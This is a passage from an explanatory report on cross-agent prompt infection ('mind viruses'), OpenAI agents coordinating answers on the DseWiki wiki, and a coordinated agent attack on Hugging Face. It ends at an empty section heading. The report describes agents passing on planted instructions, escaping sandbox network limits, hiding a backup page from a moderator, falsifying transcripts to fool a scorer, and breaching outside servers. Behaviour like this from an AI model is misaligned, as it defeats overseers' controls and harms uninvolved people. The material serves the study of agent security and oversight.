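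According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), Haiku agents in one run deleted a directory that held login credentials and a code project. They had instructions in their start-up file to respect the user's files, but the message had described the directory as a mess left by a previous user.

The infection rate stayed fairly steady from hop to hop after a small initial drop. It depended heavily on where the agent had stored the message:

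| Where the spreading agent kept the message | Share of attempts | Next agent infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Overall, about half of the attempts succeeded, so an affected agent would need to meet just over two unaffected ones for the spread to grow. Most of the difference between the rows arises because agents that started without the message in their system prompt often overlooked or dismissed it. When agents with the message in another file did pass it on, they still convinced about 55% of their partners, compared with 71% for the start-up file. A start-up file that agents can't edit would therefore slow the spread a lot, even if it made them no harder to persuade.

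Susceptibility differed between models in ways that capability doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even with the message planted in its start-up file, it refused, deleted the text and warned its partner. The researchers couldn't evolve even a harmless action that Sonnet would spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Haiku.

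Agents with an empty start-up file and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. A coding task offered some protection, mainly because affected agents got absorbed in the work and forgot to mention the message. A strong personality didn't help. An agent playing a pirate stayed in character but still installed the program and promised to pass on the instructions. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious and lowered infection considerably.

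In a further test over 20 hops, the researchers erased everything except the start-up file between conversations to track changes to the text. All four messages survived. Most copies were exact, but agents sometimes edited them, and a few edited versions infected more agents than the original. Successful changes included softer commands and a note naming a trusted agent as the source. A message could therefore become more infectious without further work by an attacker, although erasing the other files made the test very artificial.

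### The viral persona

Many of the evolved messages sound alike, whatever they're about. They refer to resonance, echoes and mirrors, describe agents as nodes that need aligning, and appeal to the fear of losing one's memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a viral persona.

This style might have evolved because it helps messages spread, or Kimi K2.5 might write mind viruses that way by default. The researchers had Kimi write new messages without any evolution and compared them with the successful evolved ones. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages and 99% of the evolved ones. The language of resonance appeared in 29% of the new messages and 22% of the evolved ones. The style therefore comes mostly from the model that writes the messages. Most other models the researchers tried wrote in a similar style, but Llama 3.3 hardly used it.

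The style still seems to help a little. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well after a model rewrote them in plain language, but the rewriting made no consistent difference to the action messages. But rewriting can itself weaken a message, and in the coding project even rewrites that kept the style did worse than the originals.

The researchers also looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated messages in this style from plain versions. They gave two open models an interest, such as a love of books, and asked each what it wanted to do. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the models contacted other agents much more often. This suggests that models associate the style with spreading ideas, but the styled messages may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which would produce the same result. A filter for talk of resonance would catch many of these messages,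 but an attacker can evade it with plainer ones, some of which also spread well when the researchers evolved them.

### A one-paragraph warning

The most encouraging result was that the action messages stopped spreading completely when the researchers added a paragraph to the start-up file. The paragraph explains that some agents carry mind viruses, and that any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a sign of one. The researchers used the first version they generated. Some protected agents also persuaded their infected partners to clean up their files.

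The researchers then tried to evolve messages that would get past the warning. They tested more than 150 messages against Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations, and let the model writing them read the full conversations to see what had gone wrong. No message got beyond one hop. The best one used much subtler language about passing itself on and infected about 5% of the agents it reached directly. In a few cases an agent carried out the action but refused to spread the message.

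This is a good result for a defence that takes so little effort, but there is reason to doubt that it would hold against a better attacker. The search used one target model and the same evolutionary method as before. That method never found a file-deleting message that Haiku would spread, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did find one. A failed search by that method is therefore weak evidence that no working message exists.

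Written defences have also failed in other tests once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two such defences against prompt injection, and attack success rates that had been as low as 1% rose above 95%. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter outside the model held. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that even models that had seemed robust were less resistant to more capable attacking models.

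But those studies count a single success as a break, while a mind virus must also get agents to pass it on, and the warning tells agents to look for messages that try to do this. If 5% of contacts succeed, each affected agent would have to reach more than 20 new agents for an outbreak to grow, and in the experiment no affected agent passed the message on. The warning could therefore prevent outbreaks even if it fails against individual attacks.

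The written rules in *AgentWorm* were much less effective. The warning may have done better because it describes the whole pattern of spread and not just one forbidden action, but the two studies also used different models and attack routes. Adding the same warning to the agents in *AgentWorm* would show how much the wording matters.

The warning may also lead agents to reject legitimate requests. Agents in real teams often have good reasons to ask each other to do something and pass the request on, such as when a project changes its file format. In one of the published conversations, a protected agent rejected a message and then apologised in case it had been a genuine test.

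### Whether the risk is limited

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They point out that a working message takes a lot of effort to produce and may fail on another model. An attacker also often doesn't need one. If several agents share a computer, compromising one is enough to reach the machine, and on a public forum it's easier to post spam than to persuade agents to repeat a message.

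The researchers could not make a message spread reliably on a copy of Moltbook, which supports this. Even when a post convinced the first agent, the message was too diluted in that agent's own post to infect the next one. The researchers got further only by having an installation program overwrite the agent's start-up file, which is closer to ordinary malware.

They also searched an archive of 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook and found about 2,000 that seemed intended to spread something. The most prominent case was an invitation to post in one section of the site and include the same invitation in future posts. A few agents reposted it, but seven accounts with synchronised timing wrote most of the posts. When those seven stopped, the others soon did too.

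The conclusion is less certain for companies that run their own networks of agents. Agents there have more reason to trust a message than they would on social media, and an attacker might have to go through several of them to reach one with access to payments or customer data. Idle agents should be rarer in a company, which would help. But once many agents are affected, the company has to clean them all at about the same time, or the remaining ones will reinfect the others. The experiments gave agents at least ten turns to talk and little else in their context, so it's unclear how well the messages would work in the middle of a long project.

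### Influence without an instruction

A warning about requests to pass something on can't help if the message contains no visible trace of the attacker's goal. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of hidden influence. Language models associate unrelated things in odd ways, so a model told to love a certain number may also become more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and picked those with the strongest effect for each of ten animals.

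They then set up a chain of six agents. The first had instructions to love the number and share that love, while the others had ordinary system prompts. The researchers asked each agent for its favourite animal and excluded the few conversations that had mentioned the animal linked to the number. For numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as usual on average, and the sixth 3.1 times as often.

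These multiples make the effect seem larger than it is. The strongest number raised the first agent's rate of naming lions 1,386-fold, so the usual rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent named lions at 3.1 times the usual rate, which is still fewer than 1 answer in 400. Talking about any number also changed the answers, and compared with random numbers, the chosen ones still had a measurable effect on the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

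Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, the average difference in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. This effect is very small, even though nothing in particular made the model resistant to it. The associations also differ between models, so a number that makes one model favour lions may have no effect on another. A chain of agents running different models would probably stop the effect.

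## DseWiki: agents using public websites to share answers

In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI wrote thousands of messages to one another on DseWiki, an almost unused German wiki about programming. While working through timed questions, they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Researchers planted the first idea in every mind-virus experiment, but there is no sign that anyone did so on DseWiki, so the agents seem to have developed the unwanted aim themselves.

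Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen discovered the messages and published them on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. DseWiki is 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI meant the agents to read the web without writing to it, but that limit failed.

### Timed questions about statistics

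Each agent had to look up answers to a series of questions, usually five. In one example that Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then waited 43 minutes and 30 seconds for the second. It could search the web and run experiments during the wait, but it didn't know the next question. From the second question onwards, the agents had very little time. One of their posts mentions a limit of 13 seconds.

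Many of the questions asked for the same American statistic in one state after another. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the technology company noze's analysis of the posts, quotes an agent that had been asked about Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia. It asked any agent further along the same sequence to add the next state. With that information, an agent could use the long wait to find the figure in advance. The order of the questions was therefore almost as valuable as the answers, as long as several agents faced the same sequence.

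According to noze, no instruction mentioned other agents or a shared channel. That is probably right, since an agent forbidden to write to the web would hardly be told to post on it. But the instructions aren't public, and Von Arx and colleagues don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the task was probably a test of hacking ability, but the posts are about looking up statistics.

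### Six weeks in May and June

The timeline below combines dates from the collusion.wiki report with a few details from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make their first known attempt to edit a public wiki, on a different site |
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in editing DseWiki, and begin posting lists of useful links |
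| 2 June | A human moderator notices the edits and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents start to message one another and share answers |
| 19 June | An agent creates a backup page to outlast the moderator's deletions |
| 20 June | An agent posts a way around a network restriction |
| 21 June | Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear |
| 22 June | The agents stop abruptly, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days |
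| 26 June | Visitors come from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on a different topic |

The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or more than one a minute. That is roughly three quarters of the DseWiki edits that the researchers found.

Von Arx and colleagues think that OpenAI discovered the message board on 21 June and probably stopped the agents the next day. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that similar activity on a different website collapsed on the same day, which a block on DseWiki alone wouldn't explain. The timing fits OpenAI having ended the whole run, but it isn't conclusive, because the run may have finished on its own.

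### Messages for later agents

According to noze, each agent ran for less than an hour and shared no memory with the others. What an agent learned was lost when it stopped running, unless it had left a note somewhere, and many of the posts were such notes.

An agent calling itself SectorAgentFeb16OAI warned the others that the session probably ended as soon as they answered the fifth question. It told them to post their result on the wiki first and then answer within the 13 seconds. Any agent that followed this advice gave up some of its limited time to help later agents and got nothing in return.

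Another agent, OpenAIResearchApr23, set up a counter on an outside website and sent it a signal about every 1.5 seconds. When the signals stopped, anyone watching could tell that the session had ended. The agent later posted a correction, because its first attempt had started late and two of its clocks ran at different speeds. A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, was alarmed by what they saw as a sign that agents were tracking their own shutdown. But the agent's message compares the end of the session with a possible sixth question, so the agent may only have wanted to know whether there would be time for one.

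Some of the agents' actions went well beyond cheating. They tried to work out the random seed behind the questions so they could predict later ones. They also impersonated the wiki's moderators and tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki, which affected people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's task.

### A page at the end of the alphabet

By 19 June, a moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. Many page names began with "DataUSA", the statistics website the agents were consulting, so the moderator would reach them early.

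One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page called ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive, which the moderator would reach last. It then posted a notice that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and told readers where to go if the page they were reading disappeared.

The backup would have been useless without the notice, because no other agent would have known where to look. The agent had to work out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages, choose a page name that would last longer, and then tell the others. This fits the definition of coordination better than most of the posts do, since the agent acted to keep the channel open for the whole group. The trick was fairly weak, because a moderator who sorted pages by date or started from Z would have found the backup at once. Deleting a page on DseWiki also leaves most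 of its edit history intact, so the researchers could later rebuild the deleted pages.

In the fastest recorded case of one agent's discovery reaching another, on 20 June, an agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later a second agent claimed to have used it successfully. In the reconstructed example, an agent had about 44 minutes between its first and second questions, so a discovery could reach other agents while they were still working on the same set of questions. noze points out that no human team fixes security flaws that fast.

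This is still only one case, and the claim that the technique worked comes from the second agent itself. The case also doesn't give an infection rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents read the post and ignored it. The technique spread poorly if 50 agents read the post and one tried it, but very well if only two read it.

### Why so many agents chose the same wiki

The agents had no agreed meeting place, and DseWiki is an unlikely choice. There are several explanations for how they ended up there together.

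noze's explanation is a focal point, an idea from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who have to meet in a city but can't talk to each other will both go to the most obvious place, because each expects the other to do the same. Copies of one model have learned the same things, so a site that seems obvious to one should seem obvious to the rest.

A LessWrong commenter suggests a simpler explanation, in which each agent may have searched separately for a site that would accept its text and found DseWiki early, without needing to consider what the others were doing. When the researchers asked a different model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site agents might be able to write to, its suggestions included early wikis. This gives the explanation some support, because if a model from another company produces this suggestion, copies of a single model very probably will too.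 The agents also tried at least one other wiki first, which looks more like searching than going straight to an agreed site.

Willison raises a third possibility, that OpenAI's training taught the agents about the wiki. If agents that found answers on DseWiki scored higher, training would have strengthened whatever led them there, and later agents would have started out knowing to look there. This could only have happened if the task was part of training, or if earlier training used similar tasks.

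The first two explanations don't easily explain the jump on 16 June on their own. If every copy of the model would find DseWiki obvious, heavy use should have begun soon after the first edit on 24 May, but it took more than three weeks. Perhaps OpenAI started running many more agents in mid-June, or the wiki only became worth visiting once it held enough answers. Training would also explain the delay. OpenAI could test this fairly easily by giving the same task to fresh copies of the model from before and after mid-June and checking which sites they tried when the wiki held no messages.

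### What the posts leave out

Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents wrote in public. OpenAI also has the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The researchers say these would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy.

The agents knew about the restrictions on them, because their posts discussed ways around them. But the posts don't show whether the agents understood these as rules that OpenAI wanted them to follow or treated them as software faults that got in the way of the task, since an agent could write the same post in either case. A chain of thought might settle this, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour.

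The posts also don't show what the agents that never posted did. Some may have found the wiki and decided that using it would be cheating, and others may have copied answers without posting. Without records of what each agent read and how it then answered, nobody can tell what share of the agents took part or how much the sharing improved their scores.

noze notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. METR could read a thousand raw transcripts, but OpenAI had decided what the investigation would cover.

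### Counting posts and agents

News reports give different totals for the agents' activity. The total of about 18,000 posts covers a handful of public wikis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 on DseWiki alone, so Ars Technica is wrong to place all 18,000 there. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, which is compatible with either number.

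All of these counts are probably slightly low, because DseWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters and the researchers couldn't recover some of the deleted pages. Their downloadable data leave out ordinary human edits but include moderators' deletions of agents' pages, so the number of entries is not the number of agents' posts.

The agents signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, roughly one for every five posts. The number of names is a poor estimate of the number of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one. Still, each session was so short that there could easily have been thousands of agents.

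Reports also differ on how long the episode lasted. The agents used DseWiki for 30 days, from 24 May to 22 June. The episode lasted six weeks if counted from the first attempt on another wiki, and about seven and a half if the July edits are included, which is close to Fortune's "roughly two months".

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own. Before that, the evidence was of mixed strength. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. According to noze, 98.5% of the edits to DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, but many other companies use it too. The visits from addresses linked to OpenAI were stronger evidence, because a company's staff would otherwise have little reason to take a sudden interest in an abandoned German wiki.

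It is much less clear what OpenAI knew and when. Willison quotes a Reuters report from 4 September in which two unnamed people say that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. As Willison says, this denial is narrow. It doesn't cover resistance from anyone else or the decision not to tell the public.

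OpenAI also said at first that it was still reviewing the incident, according to CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*. The next day, 5 September, the company acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident and promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models.

The visits to the wiki suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the messages by 21 June, almost 11 weeks before the public did. A few engineers may have seen the site in June, with senior officials understanding its importance only later. But visits from 33 addresses in one day are a lot for a problem that nobody had reported to a manager, unless some of the visits were automated.

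Neither OpenAI's final report on Hugging Face, published on 26 August, nor METR's report explicitly mentions the wiki. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that earlier training incidents were outside the scope of the investigation, which explains METR's omission. OpenAI did refer to "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May, but only in a footnote to a reply to Congress, which a later letter from Representative Casar's office quotes.

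On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask for a list of every website that its agents had used to coordinate. The office also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages over several weeks, and whether it had withheld information from METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the attack. If Von Arx and colleagues are right about the June visits, OpenAI did notice but told nobody, which is harder to explain.

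Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on public websites. The delay may still have mattered, because a public warning after the visits on 26 June would have given other companies a reason to look for agents on their sites about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It's unclear whether a warning would have prevented that attack, since both OpenAI and the researchers think a different group of agents carried it out.

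### Further sites

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites after the report came out. According to TechSpot, Reuters counted more than ten previously undisclosed sites, including wikis and university link-shortening services. A LessWrong commenter identified one of the link shorteners as Vanderbilt University's and listed several links that agents appear to have created on 18 June, during the busiest week on DseWiki. Reuters found this activity closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI said that its wider review had found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

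Later discoveries were more serious. In a report published by the AI research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security threats. They found about 30,000 requests that may have come from agents using the service to reach websites they couldn't reach directly.

On three occasions, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to hack the source:

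- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May
- Data USA, on 28 May
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 20 and 21 June.

Cable and colleagues link the second and third of these to the agents on DseWiki because the targets, methods and dates match. None of the agents involved had a task related to hacking. The attempts were small, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded, but they warn that the public records are incomplete.

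That warning seems justified. On 23 September, the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites. CPO Magazine reports that one agent had broken into a national health portal in June and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. Cable and colleagues think this probably overlaps with what they found. If so, the records showed only failed attempts and were missing a successful one.

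They also traced the activity back to 6 March, more than two months before the first attempt to edit a wiki. That day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate workarounds as the simpler ones failed. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. They found weaker traces from November 2025, when something, probably an agent, made bursts of simple requests for theme-park figures and Thai government data. The most recent activity they found was on 16 September, 11 days after OpenAI's public acknowledgement.

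Cable and colleagues say this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, which would fit Willison's explanation for DseWiki, but they don't regard it as proof. Newer models or harder tasks could produce the same trend, and it's uncertain whether the November requests came from the same agents. The records are also mostly about getting data, so they give little evidence of when agents began writing to one another.

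### Wikimedia's findings

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and on 5 October reported activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that none of the edits were on pages that general readers would see. Most were tests, but a few were potentially malicious changes to a citation tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes these changes as attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Wikimedia allows bots to edit if their owners disclose them and volunteer editors approve them, but nobody had disclosed or approved these agents.

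The volume of traffic did more harm than the edits. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the statement, describes millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

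Some agents also wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Unlike those on DseWiki, these notes don't seem to have led to coordination. noze argues that agents need only read and write in the same place to start coordinating, but on Etherpad they apparently wrote without reading one another's notes. This may be because each Etherpad document has its own address, which another agent would have to know or guess, while a wiki shows every visitor a list of recent changes.

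## The Hugging Face attack: hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some of them found a way to write to one another. Within five days, about 700 agents had taken part in an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for a way to pass their test, and as with the earlier messages on DseWiki, there is no sign that anyone planted the idea.

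The two main accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own investigation and is accompanied by a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' messages and written reasoning, which the three researchers studied at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

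### A hacking test with broken tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. It's hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability will let anyone in, so some tasks are impossible by mistake. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% are. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer only checked the flag, so a model could also pass by an unintended route.

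From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox. Some had budgets large enough to run for several days. About 95% of the agents later involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

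All the sandboxes got their software packages from one internal store, a program called Artifactory. The store didn't hide one user's activity from another, so an agent that explored it could tell that others were working at the same time. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to explore. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

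### The earlier message board

Agents had already used the store to communicate during training. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to leave their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

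OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in legitimate teamwork. An agent would leave a note as a memory aid, and another would find it and realise that another agent was there. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This makes it more plausible that training also played a part on DseWiki, as Willison suggested.

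OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the messages in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as the work of several agents together. A security alert the next day led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing all the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

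The agents soon had a new board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) explains that they now wrote their messages as folder names instead of leaving them in files. Deleting the old messages had removed what earlier agents knew, but not what the research model had learned in training while the old board existed.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board began with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The vulnerability it had to use couldn't reveal the flag, because the program threw away the relevant output. After several hours of experiments with the store, the agent realised that others could read the names of the folders it created. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas.

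Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Some agents had started another board about five hours before this one, but it never became as popular. Agents that found the main board often expressed excitement, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 each. Many of these agents came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the totals don't show how fast use of a board would spread through a fixed group. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of the agents in the test, if the reported "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the harder their task was and the longer they could reason about it.

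Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their wording. About half shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only 5% were explicitly about coordination, such as assigning a task or asking others to wait.

The agents also developed habits that made the board easier to use. On 9 July, one of them created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later, another had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The habit then spread, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that it had looked at another agent's mailbox and decided to copy "this new convention". The first two cases look like independent invention by copies of the same model. The last is clear evidence of spread, because the agent saw the idea before it changed its behaviour.

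### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that they could work out the flags from public information. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. Any agent could then get the answer to its task without solving it. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores within hours.

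The agents didn't know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. They concluded that the scorer would read the transcript, the record of everything an agent did, and fail any agent that had seen its flag too early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

Copies of one model could easily have read the same paper and made the same mistake separately. But the mistake also spread through the board, where agents posted warnings about the second check as established fact. PHASEONE10841, for example, passed the belief on to the agent that took over its work. Agents on the board could not easily disprove the belief, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer.

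The agents therefore looked for a general way to make a calculated flag look legitimate. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the board was devoted to this. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they had to hack and tried to substitute them for the originals, while others tried to find out how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of such falsification.

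### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. This second agent had a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Wijk and colleagues call the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

PHASEONE[big] influenced many agents but was never in charge of the whole group. It sent out hundreds of assignments to keep agents from duplicating one another's work. While it was active, these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share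 could be from about 15% to 50%.

The agents used a few standard words to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of a shared resource, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a team had placed an easier target program in the store, and the program disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could upload it. That agent announced a countdown, heard no objection, and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

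The agents' coordination did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

Anyone could also post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally used another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which prove that the same sender wrote a series of messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature. Even a valid signature couldn't show that the sender had any right to give orders.

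### Risking a task for the group

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. To find out whether the easier programs would load, for example, an agent had to crash its own target program. If the replacement didn't appear, the agent had no way to get the original back and would almost certainly fail.

Other experiments investigated the scorer, which runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped. An agent could leave behind a small program that reported to the board, but the agent would never see the report, and a fault in the program might spoil its score. Agent 49903, which came up with this idea, decided the risk was too high and removed its program minutes before submitting. Several others went ahead, and one of them eventually posted part of the command that starts the scorer to the board.

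PHASEONE[big] assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers with little budget left. Recruiters could be pushy. When an agent called KAM1196A tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A seems to have given in, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that it ran the experiment.

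Another agent, 53927, volunteered to try restarting its own sandbox and never came back. Within ten minutes, the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone couldn't have learned this, because the attempt would have ended its run.

Wijk and colleagues describe many such agents as altruistic, and some agents used that word in their reasoning. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated for longer, then concluded that its own chances were "maybe already near zero". Having little to lose makes the sacrifices less surprising, though agents also gave away useful discoveries when they had nothing to gain.

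### From the scorer to an outside company

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the scorer. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there containing records of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. It asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. A day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials left exposed on the public internet and posted them. By then, agents had reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package store.

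Early on 11 July, an agent called 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted the method on the board, which turned the group towards Hugging Face. An agent called MARB051 dropped its work on the scorer, posted an alert, and created a place to organise the attack, and hundreds of others followed. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and by the afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the board were related to Hugging Face.

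At about 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to different parts of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that agents eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from having access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

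Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them joined in, though some only briefly. They made up at least 480 of the roughly 700 attackers, so most attackers had already been on the board, working on something else, when the attack began.

Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company counted about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The 3,779 actions on 9 July were preparation, including the escape from OpenAI's sandbox. This may be why Fortune dates the hack to 9 July, two days before the first breach of a Hugging Face server.

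MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the attacker spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a route. The article refers to a single agent throughout, and Hugging Face's first statement described "an autonomous AI agent system". A victim sees the actions but not the message board, so it can't easily tell one persistent attacker from hundreds of agents sharing results.

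### Why they joined

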